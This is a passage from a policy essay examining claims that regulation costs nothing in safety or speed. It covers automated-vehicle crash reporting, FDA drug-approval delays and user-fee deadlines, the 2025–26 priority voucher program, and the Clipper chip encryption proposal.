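There is also a serious argument that deploying automated cars quickly would save lives. If they crash less often than people do, more people die with each year of delay, and rules written for human drivers are part of the delay. But that depends on how the cars behave, and NHTSA doesn't yet have a standard for it. In its planned rule on assessing automated driving systems, listed by the Office of Management and Budget, the agency begins by asking the public how to measure their safety, with the aim of finding objective, repeatable tests. The crash-test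 dummy of 1972 failed to meet that requirement. Meanwhile, some of the cars have been getting in the way of police, fire engines and ambulances. Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders* quotes the department as calling a vehicle that can't deal safely with emergency crews "a danger to the general public".

The department has also described delay as a safety measure. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* says the extension is "to Ensure Safe Rollout". This may be partly right, because a car that brakes for no reason can cause a crash. But NHTSA estimated in 2024 that the braking standard would save at least 360 lives a year, and the headline doesn't suggest that the delay could lead to any deaths.

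The main public record for checking such claims is the crash reports that NHTSA has required since 2021 from companies whose cars drive themselves or partly steer and brake for a human driver. NHTSA loosened the requirement in 2025 as part of Duffy's framework, saying it wanted to focus on critical safety information and drop duplicate paperwork. Companies now have five days instead of one to report a serious crash. They no longer have to report a crash involving a driver-assistance system if the worst result was a towed car, and they don't have to report a driverless car's minor scrapes if the damage is under $1,000.

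The old rules did produce several reports of the same crash, and a five-day deadline probably loses little information. The towing change loses more, because a car that misjudges a gap and has to be towed may have the same fault as one that kills somebody, and outsiders trying to find that fault now have fewer cases to study.

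## Drug approval and the patients harmed by delay

Nobody files a report when a patient dies because a useful medicine is still waiting for approval, so outsiders can't count these deaths the way they can use crash reports to count the people a car has hurt. The death certificate lists the disease, and the family may never learn that the medicine existed.

In the US, a company can't sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. The FDA can approve a drug that is harmful or useless, which statisticians call a Type I error. It can also reject or delay a good drug, a Type II error. Given the same evidence, a stricter agency makes fewer wrong approvals and more wrong rejections.

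| Mistake | Who is harmed | How people find out |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a harmful or useless drug | Patients who take it | Doctors see the injuries, and reporters can name the victims, the drug and the official |
| Rejecting or delaying a good drug | Patients who go without it | Researchers estimate a number years later, if anyone looks |

An official may have to explain to Congress why they approved a drug that injured people, but rarely why they asked for another year of data, even if more people died waiting for the drug. Drug companies do complain about delay, but people discount their complaints because the companies have money at stake.

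In their 1975 book *Regulation and Drug Development*, the pharmacologists Wardell and Lasagna tried to count the deaths from one delay in drug approval. In the late 1960s British doctors could prescribe nitrazepam, a sleeping pill that seldom kills in overdose, while the FDA had approved no pill of that type for sleep. Older sedatives and sleeping pills accidentally killed at least 3,700 Americans in five years. Judging by how widely New Zealanders took up nitrazepam, Wardell and Lasagna thought a safer pill could have prevented about a third of such deaths. They wrote that a new drug killing this many people would be a major disaster, but that these deaths had "so far gone unremarked".

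Econlib, an economics website, puts the number who may have died for lack of nitrazepam at the full 3,700. People can easily overlook or exaggerate deaths that nobody recorded.

### Thalidomide and the 1962 law

In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Under a 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug unless the FDA objected within 60 days. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, thought the safety data were poor and kept restarting the 60 days by calling the application incomplete. Late in 1961, doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to babies born with missing or shortened limbs. Thalidomide harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide but only a handful in the US, and President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal. People usually can't see whom a delay has spared, but in this case they could compare the US with Europe.

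Congress had been holding hearings on drug prices and advertising without passing much. After thalidomide it unanimously passed the Kefauver-Harris amendments of 1962. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and show the FDA their plans before testing it on people. The amendments also ended the rule that drugs were approved automatically after 60 days.

Wardell and Lasagna argued that these rules would not have prevented a disaster like thalidomide. They were right about the requirement to prove that a drug works, because thalidomide was an effective sedative. But their claim is too strong when applied to the rest of the law. Before it passed, Kelsey had needed a loophole to hold the drug back, while its maker gave tablets to more than a thousand American doctors in the name of research.

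### Fewer new drugs

From 1957 to 1961, companies introduced 233 new chemical entities in the US, meaning drugs with an active ingredient that nobody had sold before. They introduced 93 from 1962 to 1966 and 76 from 1967 to 1971.

In 1973, two years before his study of car safety, Sam Peltzman blamed the whole fall in new drugs on the amendments. He worked out how the number of new drugs had followed measures of demand, such as prescriptions and spending on doctors, between 1948 and 1962. He then projected this relationship forward and attributed the shortfall to the law. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a profile in a libertarian magazine, summarises his findings that the law halved the number of new drugs a year, doubled the cost of developing one, and imposed a net cost of $300–400 million a year in preventable sickness and death. To illustrate the harm of delay, Peltzman estimated that holding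 back the first effective tuberculosis drugs for two years would have caused 13,000 deaths.

The FDA first replied that the missing drugs were no loss. Its commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, said in 1974 that the flow of truly important drugs had held steady for 22 years. Peltzman had examined a version of this claim and found that three groups of experts judged that fewer than 10% of new drugs were ineffective, both before and after 1962.

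A much bigger review, by the National Academy of Sciences, gave the FDA more support. The Academy examined the drugs approved between 1938 and 1962, and by 1984 the FDA had found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. Many of these were mixtures or new versions of old ingredients, so their removal doesn't explain why companies introduced fewer new chemical entities. Removing them still greatly benefited the patients who had been paying for them.

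The decline in new drugs had other possible causes. The FDA suggested that researchers had used up the easy discoveries. The economist Stanley Lebergott thought that thalidomide had frightened doctors and drug firms so badly that the number of new drugs would have fallen even if the FDA's staff "had gone fishing". Peltzman's method couldn't separate the effects of these causes from the effect of the law.

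Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, compared the US with Britain. British firms worked with the same science, and thalidomide had been sold there, but Britain did not require formal proof that a drug worked until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about threefold in Britain and sixfold in the US. If the US would have had a threefold fall anyway, the 1962 US law roughly doubled the cost of a new drug. Their detailed estimates were that the law multiplied the cost by 1.8 to 2.3, which accounts for more than a third of the total rise. They had only two years of British data from before 1962, but they chose assumptions that would understate the law's effect. Peltzman was probably right that the law reduced innovation but wrong to blame it for the entire fall.

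Small companies lost more than large ones. Grabowski and Vernon found in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* that innovation became more concentrated in big multinational firms.

### The drug lag

Wardell (1973), in *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain*, compared what doctors in the two countries could prescribe. Between 1962 and 1971, nearly four times as many new drugs became available only in Britain as only in the US. Of the drugs that reached both countries at different times, about twice as many came to Britain first as to the US first. He called this the drug lag. The US was the 51st country to get rifampin, an important tuberculosis drug.

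Schmidt conceded the lag but told Time's *Medicine* column that American patients had not suffered from it. This was a no-conflict claim, since it meant Americans got the world's most careful drug review and lost nothing by waiting for it. In the 1979 article *Rx*, Wardell complained that successive commissioners had denied the lag existed while promising to abolish it.

One FDA defence of the lag was that it had kept out dangerous drugs such as practolol, a heart drug that had damaged some British patients' eyes. Wardell replied that practolol, properly used, would save at least 10,000 American heart attack patients a year, far more than it would hurt. In 1981 the FDA approved a similar drug, timolol, for heart attack survivors and estimated that it would save 7,000 to 10,000 lives a year, close to Wardell's figure for practolol.

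Critics have treated that announcement as an admission that tens of thousands of people had died waiting. The charge is only partly fair, because the trial that proved timolol's benefit had been published just seven months earlier. People may well have died because nobody ran such a trial sooner, but that is different from the FDA delaying approval after it had proof.

Wardell's best example was also less clear-cut than he expected. In 1969 an FDA reviewer blocked a company's trial of aspirin for preventing second heart attacks, and the government started its own in 1974. Wardell predicted that if the result was positive, the delay would prove extremely harmful. The trial found no reduction in deaths. Larger studies in the 1980s did find that aspirin saves lives, so he was right in the end, though a single trial in 1969 might easily have given the wrong answer.

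*The drug lag*, an update covering 1977 to 1987, found that the US was still 1.9 years behind Britain on average.

### Does strict approval help sell drugs?

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who wrote a long history of the FDA, has argued that the agency's strictness helps create the market for medicines. Patients can't tell a good drug from a bad one, and often their doctors can't either. If they trust the agency's screening, they will take new drugs and pay well for them.

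Suppose a working drug is worth $100 to a patient and a bad one does $60 of harm. If half the drugs on sale are bad, the average drug is worth $20 to a patient who can't tell good drugs from bad ones. If only one in ten is bad, the average drug is worth $84. An industry that sold half as many drugs after strict screening could still earn about twice as much.

This is a good argument for having a gatekeeper, and it explains why big drug companies seldom ask Congress to abolish the FDA. It is a weaker defence of any particular delay. Once patients trust the agency, another year of testing may add little to that trust, while sick patients still wait the extra year. By Peltzman's figures, bad drugs were already rare among new chemical entities before 1962, which would leave less trust to gain.

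### AIDS activists at the FDA

People harmed by a delay in drug approval usually don't know it, but AIDS patients in the 1980s did. Many were young, lived near each other in a few cities, expected to die within a couple of years, and followed news of experimental drugs. In 1987 activists in New York founded ACT UP, the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power.

On 11 October 1988, more than a thousand protesters surrounded the FDA's headquarters in Maryland. Some lay down under cardboard tombstones with messages blaming the agency for their deaths. The artist David Wojnarowicz, who died in 1992, wore a jacket with a message telling people to drop his body on the FDA's steps if he died of AIDS. The protest showed the public who would be harmed by delay while those people were still alive.

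The FDA was already preparing new rules, and later that month it announced that it could approve drugs for life-threatening diseases after fewer trials. Officials then set up a "parallel track", which gave experimental drugs to patients who couldn't join a trial. From 1992 the agency could approve a drug for a serious disease on an early sign of benefit, such as a rise in immune cells, but the company then had to confirm that patients did better. That year Congress also let the agency charge companies fees in return for meeting review deadlines, and people still argue about how the change affected safety.

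Activists also learned the risk of accepting a treatment on too little evidence. The FDA had approved the first AIDS drug, AZT, in 1987, after a trial in which 19 patients on placebo and one on AZT died. Doctors then began giving it to people who were infected but still well, and in 1993 a large European trial found that this early treatment did not help them live longer. In 1994 the Treatment Action Group, which had split from ACT UP, infuriated other activists by asking the FDA not to approve a new drug called saquinavir without a larger trial.

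Strict approval doesn't stop desperate people from taking untested drugs. AIDS patients formed buyers' clubs to import them. In *Peltzman Revisited*, Mulligan (2022) found heavy use of treatments outside the FDA's control before approval, and argued that an accounting of the agency's costs must include the harm those treatments do.

Patients with other diseases seldom had this much influence. In 2002 Carpenter reported that the FDA reviewed drugs faster when the disease had wealthier patient organisations and more press coverage. Faster reviews help well-organised patients but can leave others as badly off as before.

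### Weighing both mistakes

A more even-handed approach counts the harm from approving ineffective drugs and from rejecting effective ones for every disease, whether or not its patients can protest. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) used this approach in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* to calculate how strict a trial should be.

In a simple trial, half the patients get the new drug and half get a placebo or the existing treatment. A useless drug can do well by luck, so the usual test has a threshold that a useless drug would pass only 2.5% of the time. Montazerhodjat and Lo pointed out that this figure came from other industries, in particular manufacturing, and takes no account of how ill the patients are. Their analysis is Bayesian, meaning that it starts with a probability, set before the trial, that the drug works. Its inputs are:

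- *p*, the chance that the drug works, which they set at 50%
- *N*, the number of people with the disease, and *n*, the number in each half of the trial
- *s*, the harm side effects do to each patient, on a scale from 0 (full health) to 1 (death), which they set at 0.07 from national data on medical treatment
- *d*, the harm the disease does to each patient on the same scale, which they calculated as deaths plus years lived with disability, divided by deaths plus the number of people with the disease
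- *a*, the chance of approving the drug if it is useless, and *b*, the chance of rejecting it if it works

The expected harm is then

(1 − *p*) × (*aNs* + *ns*) + *p* × (*bNd* + 0.00004 × *nNd*)

If a drug is useless, its side effects hurt the people who take it in the trial and, after a wrong approval, everyone with the disease. If it works, a wrong rejection leaves everyone with the disease as ill as before, and a larger trial makes them wait longer for it. Montazerhodjat and Lo counted the wait added by each extra patient in each half of the trial as 0.00004 of the harm of a wrong rejection. With about 1,000 patients in each half, the wait is 4% as bad as a wrong rejection.

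The best threshold is the one that makes the total as small as possible. Let *g* be the average gap between the results of a working drug and a useless one, measured in standard errors (the typical size of a chance fluctuation). The drug should then pass if it beats the placebo by at least

*g*/2 − ln(*r*)/*g*, where *r* = *pd* / ((1 − *p*)*s*)

If both mistakes are equally bad and equally likely, *r* is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the threshold lies halfway between the two results. For pancreatic cancer, *d* is 0.71, so *r* is about 10. The best trial has 1,027 patients in each half, which makes *g* about 2.83. The threshold is therefore 1.42 − 0.82, or 0.60 standard errors, instead of the usual 1.96, and a useless drug would pass more than a quarter of the time.

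| Disease | Harm per patient (*d*) | Americans with it | Best chance of approving a useless drug (*a*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 23,000 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 78,000 | 16.6% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 23.7 million | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 3.7 million | 1.2% |

Prostate cancer counts as mild here because most men with it live for years. Its harm per patient is less than the 0.07 for side effects, so the best threshold is stricter than 2.5%. The published version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), gives best thresholds of 23.9–27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2–1.5% for prostate cancer.

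For pancreatic cancer, the usual threshold would reject about 19% of working drugs, while the looser one would reject about 1% in a trial of the same size. Under the formula, the expected harm after the trial is about five times as high with the usual threshold.

These results depend heavily on the 50% guess. Montazerhodjat and Lo report that if the drug had a 60% chance of working, the best value of *a* for pancreatic cancer would be 51.2%, which means approving a drug even if patients who took it did very slightly worse than those on placebo. If only one drug in ten worked, the same formula and trial size would give about 8%. Montazerhodjat and Lo also used the same side-effect figure for every drug, though some cancer drugs are far more toxic than an average treatment, and they left out what patients and insurers would pay for drugs that do nothing.

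A looser threshold would also change which drugs companies test. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2023) reports that companies abandon an estimated 30,000 candidates for each drug that reaches the final stage of trials. Suppose a trial costs $50 million and approval is worth $1 billion. With a 27.9% chance of approval, a company could expect to make $229 million by testing a drug it knew was useless. If companies tested such drugs, the 50% guess would be far too high.

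Bates and colleagues say that to prevent this, the chance of approving a useless drug must be less than the cost of the trial divided by the profit from approval, a ratio of 5% here. They suggest a quarter of that, or 1.25%. But they think current rules are too strict for typical drugs. The FDA usually wants two successful trials, and a useless drug would pass both only about 0.06% of the time. Their model assumes that a useless drug earns as much as a good one, although insurers may refuse to pay for it and patients may sue.

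Carpenter's argument about trust also applies here. Even if half of all candidates worked, about 22% of the pancreatic cancer drugs approved under the looser threshold would be ineffective, compared with 3% under the usual one. Doctors would have good reason to treat approval as weaker evidence. Dying patients might still prefer the looser threshold to waiting. Montazerhodjat and Lo proposed that the FDA ask a board of patient representatives to help put numbers on the two kinds of harm.

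The FDA has moved slightly towards this. According to *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026), the agency's new draft guidance still discusses holding Bayesian trials to the usual rate of wrong approvals in some settings, but lets the agency and a company agree on a different standard in specific cases.

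## Faster drug review promised at no cost to safety

Critics of the drug lag got much of what they wanted in 1992, when the Prescription Drug User Fee Act gave the FDA money to hire more reviewers in return for faster decisions. Officials have promised ever since that faster review doesn't make patients less safe. The usual no-conflict claim is the converse, that a safety measure won't slow anybody down. Researchers have had more than thirty years of drug approvals to test the officials' promise against.

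### What the companies paid for

The law, U.S. Congress' *Public Law 102-571* (1992), created three kinds of fee for companies that make prescription drugs.

| Fee | 1993 | 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Each application with new clinical data | $100,000 | $233,000 |
| Each factory, every year | $60,000 | $138,000 |
| Each product on sale, every year | $6,000 | $14,000 |
| Expected total from all companies | $36 million | $84 million |

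A company owes the application fee whether or not the FDA approves its drug. Generic drugs were exempt, and a small firm with no product on the market yet paid half the fee, a year later than other companies.

Congress did not put the deadlines in the law, which refers to letters from the FDA's commissioner, David Kessler. *User Fees to Fund Faster Reviews* (Henkel, 1995), an article in the FDA's own magazine, said the agency aimed to decide on standard applications within 12 months and on priority applications, for drugs that offer a significant advance, within six. A decision could be a refusal or a request for more data.

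The industry had good reason to agree. Supporters expected the Act to halve review times by 1997 and save up to $65 million in development costs per drug, according to a law firm's memo to clients, Hyman, Phelps & McNamara's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992* (1992). Even a hundredth of that saving would more than cover the application fee.

The law set no fine for a missed deadline, but it expired after five years, and the FDA's reliance on the fees gave it a strong motive to be on time. In *Testimony on Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 (PDUFA)*, Friedman (1997), a senior FDA official, told Congress that without an assurance of renewal by July the agency would have to start dismantling the programme and cutting jobs. By 2001 the fees paid for nearly half of the FDA's drug reviews.

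### "Without sacrificing high public health standards"

The 1992 law opens with a finding that "prompt approval of safe and effective new drugs" is critical to public health. The finding is hard to object to because it covers only drugs that are safe and effective. But the review is how regulators find out whether a drug is safe and effective, and Congress wanted to shorten it.

Kessler told Congress after the first year of fees that the FDA had not lowered its standards, according to The Pharma Letter's *FDA User Fees Have Helped Improve New Drug Review*. Friedman said in 1997 that the FDA was meeting demanding goals "without sacrificing high public health standards" and had approved "twice as many drugs in half the time" as before the Act. When Congress renewed the fees in 2002, a news release from HHS (2002), the FDA's parent department, quoted the FDA's deputy commissioner on becoming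 more efficient "while maintaining our high standards of safety".

These statements are mostly about standards, meaning the evidence a company must supply, and the Act didn't change those. But a reviewer who applies the same standard in less time can miss more. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues compare the FDA to a professor whose dean allows at most 30 minutes to grade a term paper. A professor who used to take 15 minutes will carry on as before, while one who took an hour may do a worse job, even with the same idea of what deserves an A.

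### An empty queue

The promise was partly true. Before the fees, approval took an average of 22 months, partly because the FDA was short of staff. If reviewers studied an application for 10 of those months and left it waiting for the other 12, the wait protected nobody, and extra staff could eliminate it without shortening the study.

The FDA did hire the staff. GAO's *Food And Drug Administration* (2002) found that the number of drug reviewers rose by 77% between 1993 and 2001. The median approval time fell from 27 months to 14 for standard drugs and from 21 months to 6 for priority drugs. Kessler said the fees had also made companies submit better data the first time, which is another way to shorten reviews without making patients less safe.

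In 1997, in exchange for renewal of its user-fee program, the FDA agreed to shorten its review goal for standard drugs from 12 months to 10 and to meet promptly with companies during drug development. In 2001 its reviewers scheduled 1,361 such meetings and wrote minutes for 1,222. GAO reported that reviewers were skipping training and leaving at higher rates than scientists at comparable agencies. Once the backlog of applications is cleared, a shorter deadline leaves less time to study each drug unless the agency can find more reviewers.

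Reviewers could still meet a deadline without approving a drug, by writing to the company that the drug was approvable if the company settled certain questions. They did this more often as the deadlines tightened. The FDA approved 54% of standard applications in the first round of review in 1998, but only 37% in 2001. The median approval time for standard drugs with a new active ingredient went back up from 13 months to 20. This is evidence against the simplest criticism of the Act, that it forced officials to approve drugs.

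The fee program also reduced safety work that protected people who weren't taking new drugs. To collect the fees, the FDA had to keep its own spending on drug reviews at the 1992 level plus inflation, and it usually spent more than required to be sure of qualifying. Congress also gave it too little money for pay rises. Between 1992 and 2000, staff on all its other work, including food safety and medical devices, fell from 7,736 to 6,571, and the agency inspected device makers less often. GAO's figures don't separate the effect of the fees from that of the pay rises.

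The law also barred the FDA from spending fees on watching for side effects once a drug was on sale, even though faster approval makes that work more useful. Congress relaxed this ban in the *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments of 2002*, which added "the assurance of drug safety" to the purposes of the fees. The agency then planned to spend about $71 million in fees on this monitoring over five years.

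### Approvals in the last two months

Daniel Carpenter, the Harvard political scientist who argued that strict approval helps sell drugs, studied the deadlines with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn in a 2008 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They found that approvals bunched up in the weeks before a deadline. The odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline as for drugs approved at other times.

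The odds ratio of 5.5 had a 95% confidence interval of 1.3 to 27.8, so the data were consistent with odds anywhere from slightly to enormously higher. Intervals get that wide when there are very few cases. FDA staff, including the economist Clark Nardinelli, challenged the analysis in a letter to the journal, and with so few withdrawals a small correction can change the result a great deal. For example, if 5 of 100 drugs approved near a deadline were withdrawn, compared with 2 of 200 others, the odds ratio would be 5.2. If one of those five had the wrong approval date and belonged with the others, the ratio would drop to 2.8. The figure of 5.5 is too fragile to quote without mentioning the dispute, though people often do.

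The 2012 follow-up by Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues is better evidence because it covers a longer period and more kinds of safety problem, and because it uses matching, which compares drugs that are alike in the ways researchers can measure. Decisions again clustered before deadlines, and the drugs approved then had more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. Carpenter and colleagues link these problems to tens of thousands of additional hospitalisations, adverse reactions and deaths. Using data on the FDA's advisory committees, they suggest that the problems originate late in the review, when officials should be settling the wording of the label and the plans for managing risks.

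They also explain why an agency might rush a decision to meet a deadline. A missed deadline is obvious at once, but a poor decision shows up years later, if at all. The deadlines were supposed to correct officials' old bias towards delay, and may have overcorrected it in the last few weeks of a review.

A defender of the deadlines could argue that difficult drugs take longer to review, so they are more likely to be still under review at the deadline, and that they are also more likely to cause problems afterwards. Matching can't rule this out, because reviewers may see warning signs that aren't in any database.

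Carpenter's studies are evidence against deciding under deadline pressure, but they provide little evidence against quick reviews in general. A drug that the FDA approved four months early had a quicker review than one approved on the last day, yet it counts among the safer group. This distinction may be why a Tufts University study, summarised in Pink Sheet's *FDA Drug Withdrawal Rate In Post-User Fee Era Higher Than Pre-PDUFA*, found no correlation between the speed of a review and whether the drug later came off the market.

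### Before and after 1992

Other researchers have compared all the drugs approved before the Act with all those approved after it. In 2002, GAO found that 3.10% of the drugs approved in the eight years before the fees had been withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with 3.47% of those approved in the eight years after. The rise was sharper within the second period, from 1.56% of drugs approved from 1993 to 1996 to 5.34% of those approved from 1997 to 2000, after the deadlines tightened.

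The FDA objected that the numbers were too small to show anything. The percentages for the two halves represent 2 of 128 drugs and 7 of 131. GAO stood by its analysis, but the old rate would have produced eight withdrawals over the full eight years, only one fewer than the actual nine, and the jump between the halves could be partly luck.

Withdrawal is also a rough measure of danger. Lotronex, a drug for irritable bowel syndrome, came off the market in 2000, within a year of its approval, after some patients developed serious bowel complications. Other patients campaigned for its return, and in 2002 the FDA allowed it back under restrictions. The painkiller Vioxx, approved in 1999, was not withdrawn until 2004, too late for GAO to count it.

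Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues (2006), in *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, therefore looked at black-box warnings, the most serious kind the FDA puts on a label. They covered every drug with a new active ingredient that companies submitted between May 1981 and February 2006 and later sold. The rate of warnings did not differ significantly before and after the Act, and they found no support for the charge that speed had compromised safety. Nardinelli, who signed the FDA's letter against Carpenter's study, was a co-author.

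By contrast, *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (2014) found that, with up to 16 years of follow-up, 26.7 per 100 drugs approved after the Act got a new black-box warning after approval or came off the market, compared with 21.2 per 100 approved before it.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. A warning on the label at approval shows that reviewers spotted the danger and accepted it, and Begosh and colleagues found such warnings more common on priority drugs. A warning added later shows that reviewers missed the danger or could not have known about it. Drugs approved shortly before 2006 had also had little time to receive later warnings. But the 2014 study could not establish what caused the increase, and the FDA may have become quicker to issue warnings, for instance after the Vioxx scandal.

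Public Citizen, a consumer group that has long criticised the fees, surveyed FDA medical reviewers in 1998. According to *GAO Report Backs Link Between Drug User Fees and Higher Rate* (Lurie, 2002), the reviewers said they had opposed 27 drugs that the agency approved in the previous three years. Reviewers disagree with their managers under any system, and without a similar survey from before 1992, nobody can say whether disagreement had increased.

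Faster approval can also reduce safety somewhat even if every review is perfect, because the country that approves a drug first discovers its rare side effects in its own patients. Friedman told Congress with some pride that of 15 drugs recently approved in both the US and the European Union, the US had approved 11 first. Under the drug lag, Americans often got a drug after Europeans had been taking it for years, and could learn from the Europeans' experience. Trials rarely replace that experience. If a side effect occurs in one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives the drug to 3,000 people has only about a one in four chance of including even one case.

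### A real loss and a net gain

None of this shows that the Act was a mistake, because earlier access to drugs also saves lives. In a 2008 paper, the economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that faster approval was worth $14 billion to $31 billion to patients and drug companies together, which they converted into 140,000 to 310,000 life-years. Their extreme upper bound for the harm done by drugs submitted under the Act and later withdrawn was 56,000 life-years.

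Philipson and colleagues estimated the gain in life-years by valuing the drugs in dollars and dividing by about $100,000 per life-year, not by counting patients who lived longer. Company profits made up $7 billion to $11 billion of the total value. Patients' share alone comes to between 70,000 and 200,000 life-years, which is still above the upper bound on the harm, though not by much at the low end.

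Their bound on the harm includes every injury from a withdrawn drug, even if a slower FDA would also have approved the drug, but it leaves out injuries from drugs that stayed on sale with a late warning. The Act probably did more good than harm. In a footnote to the 2012 follow-up, Carpenter and colleagues also allow that deadlines may bring net benefits if they speed up decisions enough to outweigh the harms.

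Both sides can be right, because faster review can help patients overall and still reduce safety. Suppose it brings 100 drugs to patients a year sooner, and each drug adds 1,000 life-years in that extra year. It also lets through one harmful drug that a slower review would have caught, and patients lose 20,000 life-years before it comes off the market. The net gain is 80,000 life-years, but safety has fallen, and the people who took the harmful drug are mostly not the people who gained from the others.

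Now suppose each of the 100 drugs is only a little better than existing treatments and is worth 150 life-years in its first year. The gain shrinks to 15,000 life-years while the loss stays at 20,000, so the same policy does more harm than good. An official could say "without sacrificing standards" in either case, because the phrase omits both the loss and the size of the gain, which are needed to judge whether faster review does more good than harm. The officials could have made the good argument that the gains were probably larger than the losses, but they mostly made the weaker one that standards would not suffer.

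Admitting the loss would also have helped the FDA find ways to reduce it. If the gain came mainly from hiring reviewers and the harm mainly from the last few weeks before a deadline, the agency could keep the staff and relax the deadline. It later did something similar. Under the 2012 renewal of the fees, the review period for drugs with a new active ingredient starts only after the 60 days in which staff check that the application is complete, which gave reviewers two more months. The agency also added a meeting with the company late in the review, close to the stage where Carpenter and colleagues had located the problem.

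### One to two months

In June 2025 the FDA announced a much bigger speedup, the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher. A drug with a voucher would get a decision one to two months after its final application, instead of the usual 10 to 12. Sara Brenner, the agency's second-in-command, said in the news release that the FDA could do this "without cutting any corners on safety or scientific evaluation".

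Some of the planned time savings were harmless. Companies had to send in their manufacturing data and draft label at least 60 days early, and could submit most of the rest before their trials had finished. Reviewers could therefore do much of the reading before the official review period began. A panel of specialists would then decide the case in a one-day meeting, as hospital doctors do for a cancer patient. The agency could still take longer if the data were incomplete or ambiguous.

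Other parts of the plan were harder to defend as a service to patients. FDA's web page *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* lists five priorities that can earn a voucher. Three concern medical need, and the other two are making drugs in the US and making them affordable. Those may be good aims, but where a drug is made doesn't change how urgently patients need it. According to the Associated Press (2026), the White House repeatedly announced vouchers alongside drug companies' promises to cut their prices.

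The Associated Press also spoke to seven current or recently departed FDA staff. They described a review of Eli Lilly's weight-loss pill in which the company wanted the 60-day completeness check done in one week and accepted two weeks. One person said data on the pill's chemistry seemed to be missing, and that a senior official told reviewers they could overlook the regulations if the science was sound. A committee of senior leaders voted on final approval and staff reviewers had no vote, though the FDA's web page says its drug centres decide in the normal way. The head of the drug centre declined to sign off on voucher approvals because he doubted they were legal. Brenner, who had promised that nobody would cut corners, was next in line to sign and also declined.

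Aaron Kesselheim, a professor at Harvard Medical School, told the Associated Press that the FDA "cannot do the same detailed review" in one to two months. Richard Pazdur, who had briefly run the drug centre, was less categorical, stressing that some applications take longer to review than others, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former FDA Drug Chief Warns About Focus on Speed in Voucher Plan* (2026). A uniform target doesn't allow for that difference. The centre had also lost about a fifth of its staff within a year. Reviewers who hurry one drug through have less time for the others, so patients waiting for a drug without a voucher may have had to wait longer.

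The safeguard worked at least twice. In January 2026 Reuters reported from internal documents that FDA scientists had delayed two voucher decisions. They delayed a decision on a drug for a rare blood disorder by two weeks over its trial data and the risk of abuse, and one on Sanofi's diabetes drug Tzield by more than a month after reports of a seizure, a blood clot and a death among patients. Patients in trials sometimes die for unrelated reasons, so the reviewers needed the extra weeks to investigate.

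The programme also had a clear success. According to BioSpace's *9 Months In, FDA's New Priority Voucher Program Still Clouded With Uncertainty* (2026), it sped up the review of a two-drug combination for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, that had cut the risk of death by 54% in a large trial. An eight-month delay would have led to deaths among those patients. Delaying a higher dose of the weight-loss drug Wegovy, which also went through on a voucher, would have done much less harm because the lower dose was already on sale.

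The FDA had planned no more than five vouchers at first, but it awarded 22, and by November 2026 it had approved 12 of the drugs. Several reached patients at least eight months sooner than they otherwise would have. Nobody can yet say whether the promise about safety held. At the withdrawal rate GAO found, about 3.5%, the expected number of eventual withdrawals among 12 drugs is 0.4. If faster review doubled the risk, the expected number would be 0.8, and counting withdrawals could not distinguish the two rates even after many years.

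On 12 November 2026 Reuters reported that the FDA had shelved the programme. *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026) summarises the Reuters report, according to which the agency had awarded no vouchers since its commissioner, Marty Makary, left in May, and career scientists had taken back control of the timetable for the nine drugs still in the programme. A health department spokeswoman disputed the report, saying that the pilot was continuing and that the FDA was using comments from a June public hearing to refine it.

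## Cybersecurity left to voluntary action because security was said to pay

Drug companies need FDA approval before they can sell a drug, but no US agency approves an operating system before it goes on sale. For about 25 years, presidents of both parties relied mainly on the market to make computers secure. That policy rests on the claim that security doesn't conflict with profit. If protection against hackers saves a company more than it costs, the company will buy it without any law, and a law would only add paperwork. This goes further than the Porter hypothesis, which assumes that firms need a rule to make them notice their savings.

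### A chip for privacy and policing

The US government made an early no-conflict claim about computer security in April 1993. Encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it, was becoming cheap enough for ordinary telephones, and the police feared losing their wiretaps. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) announced a chip called Clipper that would encrypt phone calls. Two databases would each store half of each device's key, and officials with legal authority for a wiretap could get both halves and listen in. Buying the chip would be voluntary.

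The statement began by admitting "sometimes competing interests of economic growth, privacy and law enforcement". In the questions and answers attached to it, the White House called this tension false and said both concerns "can be, and in fact are, harmoniously balanced". It also promised that Clipper would be more secure, more convenient and cheaper than other products then readily available.

Clipper was probably better than an ordinary phone, which had no encryption, but its buyers gave up encryption that only they could unlock. Anyone who stole from both databases could listen to their calls, and foreign customers had little reason to buy a phone whose keys were kept in Washington. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online, complained the same day that the government had decided before hearing from the public (EFF 1993).

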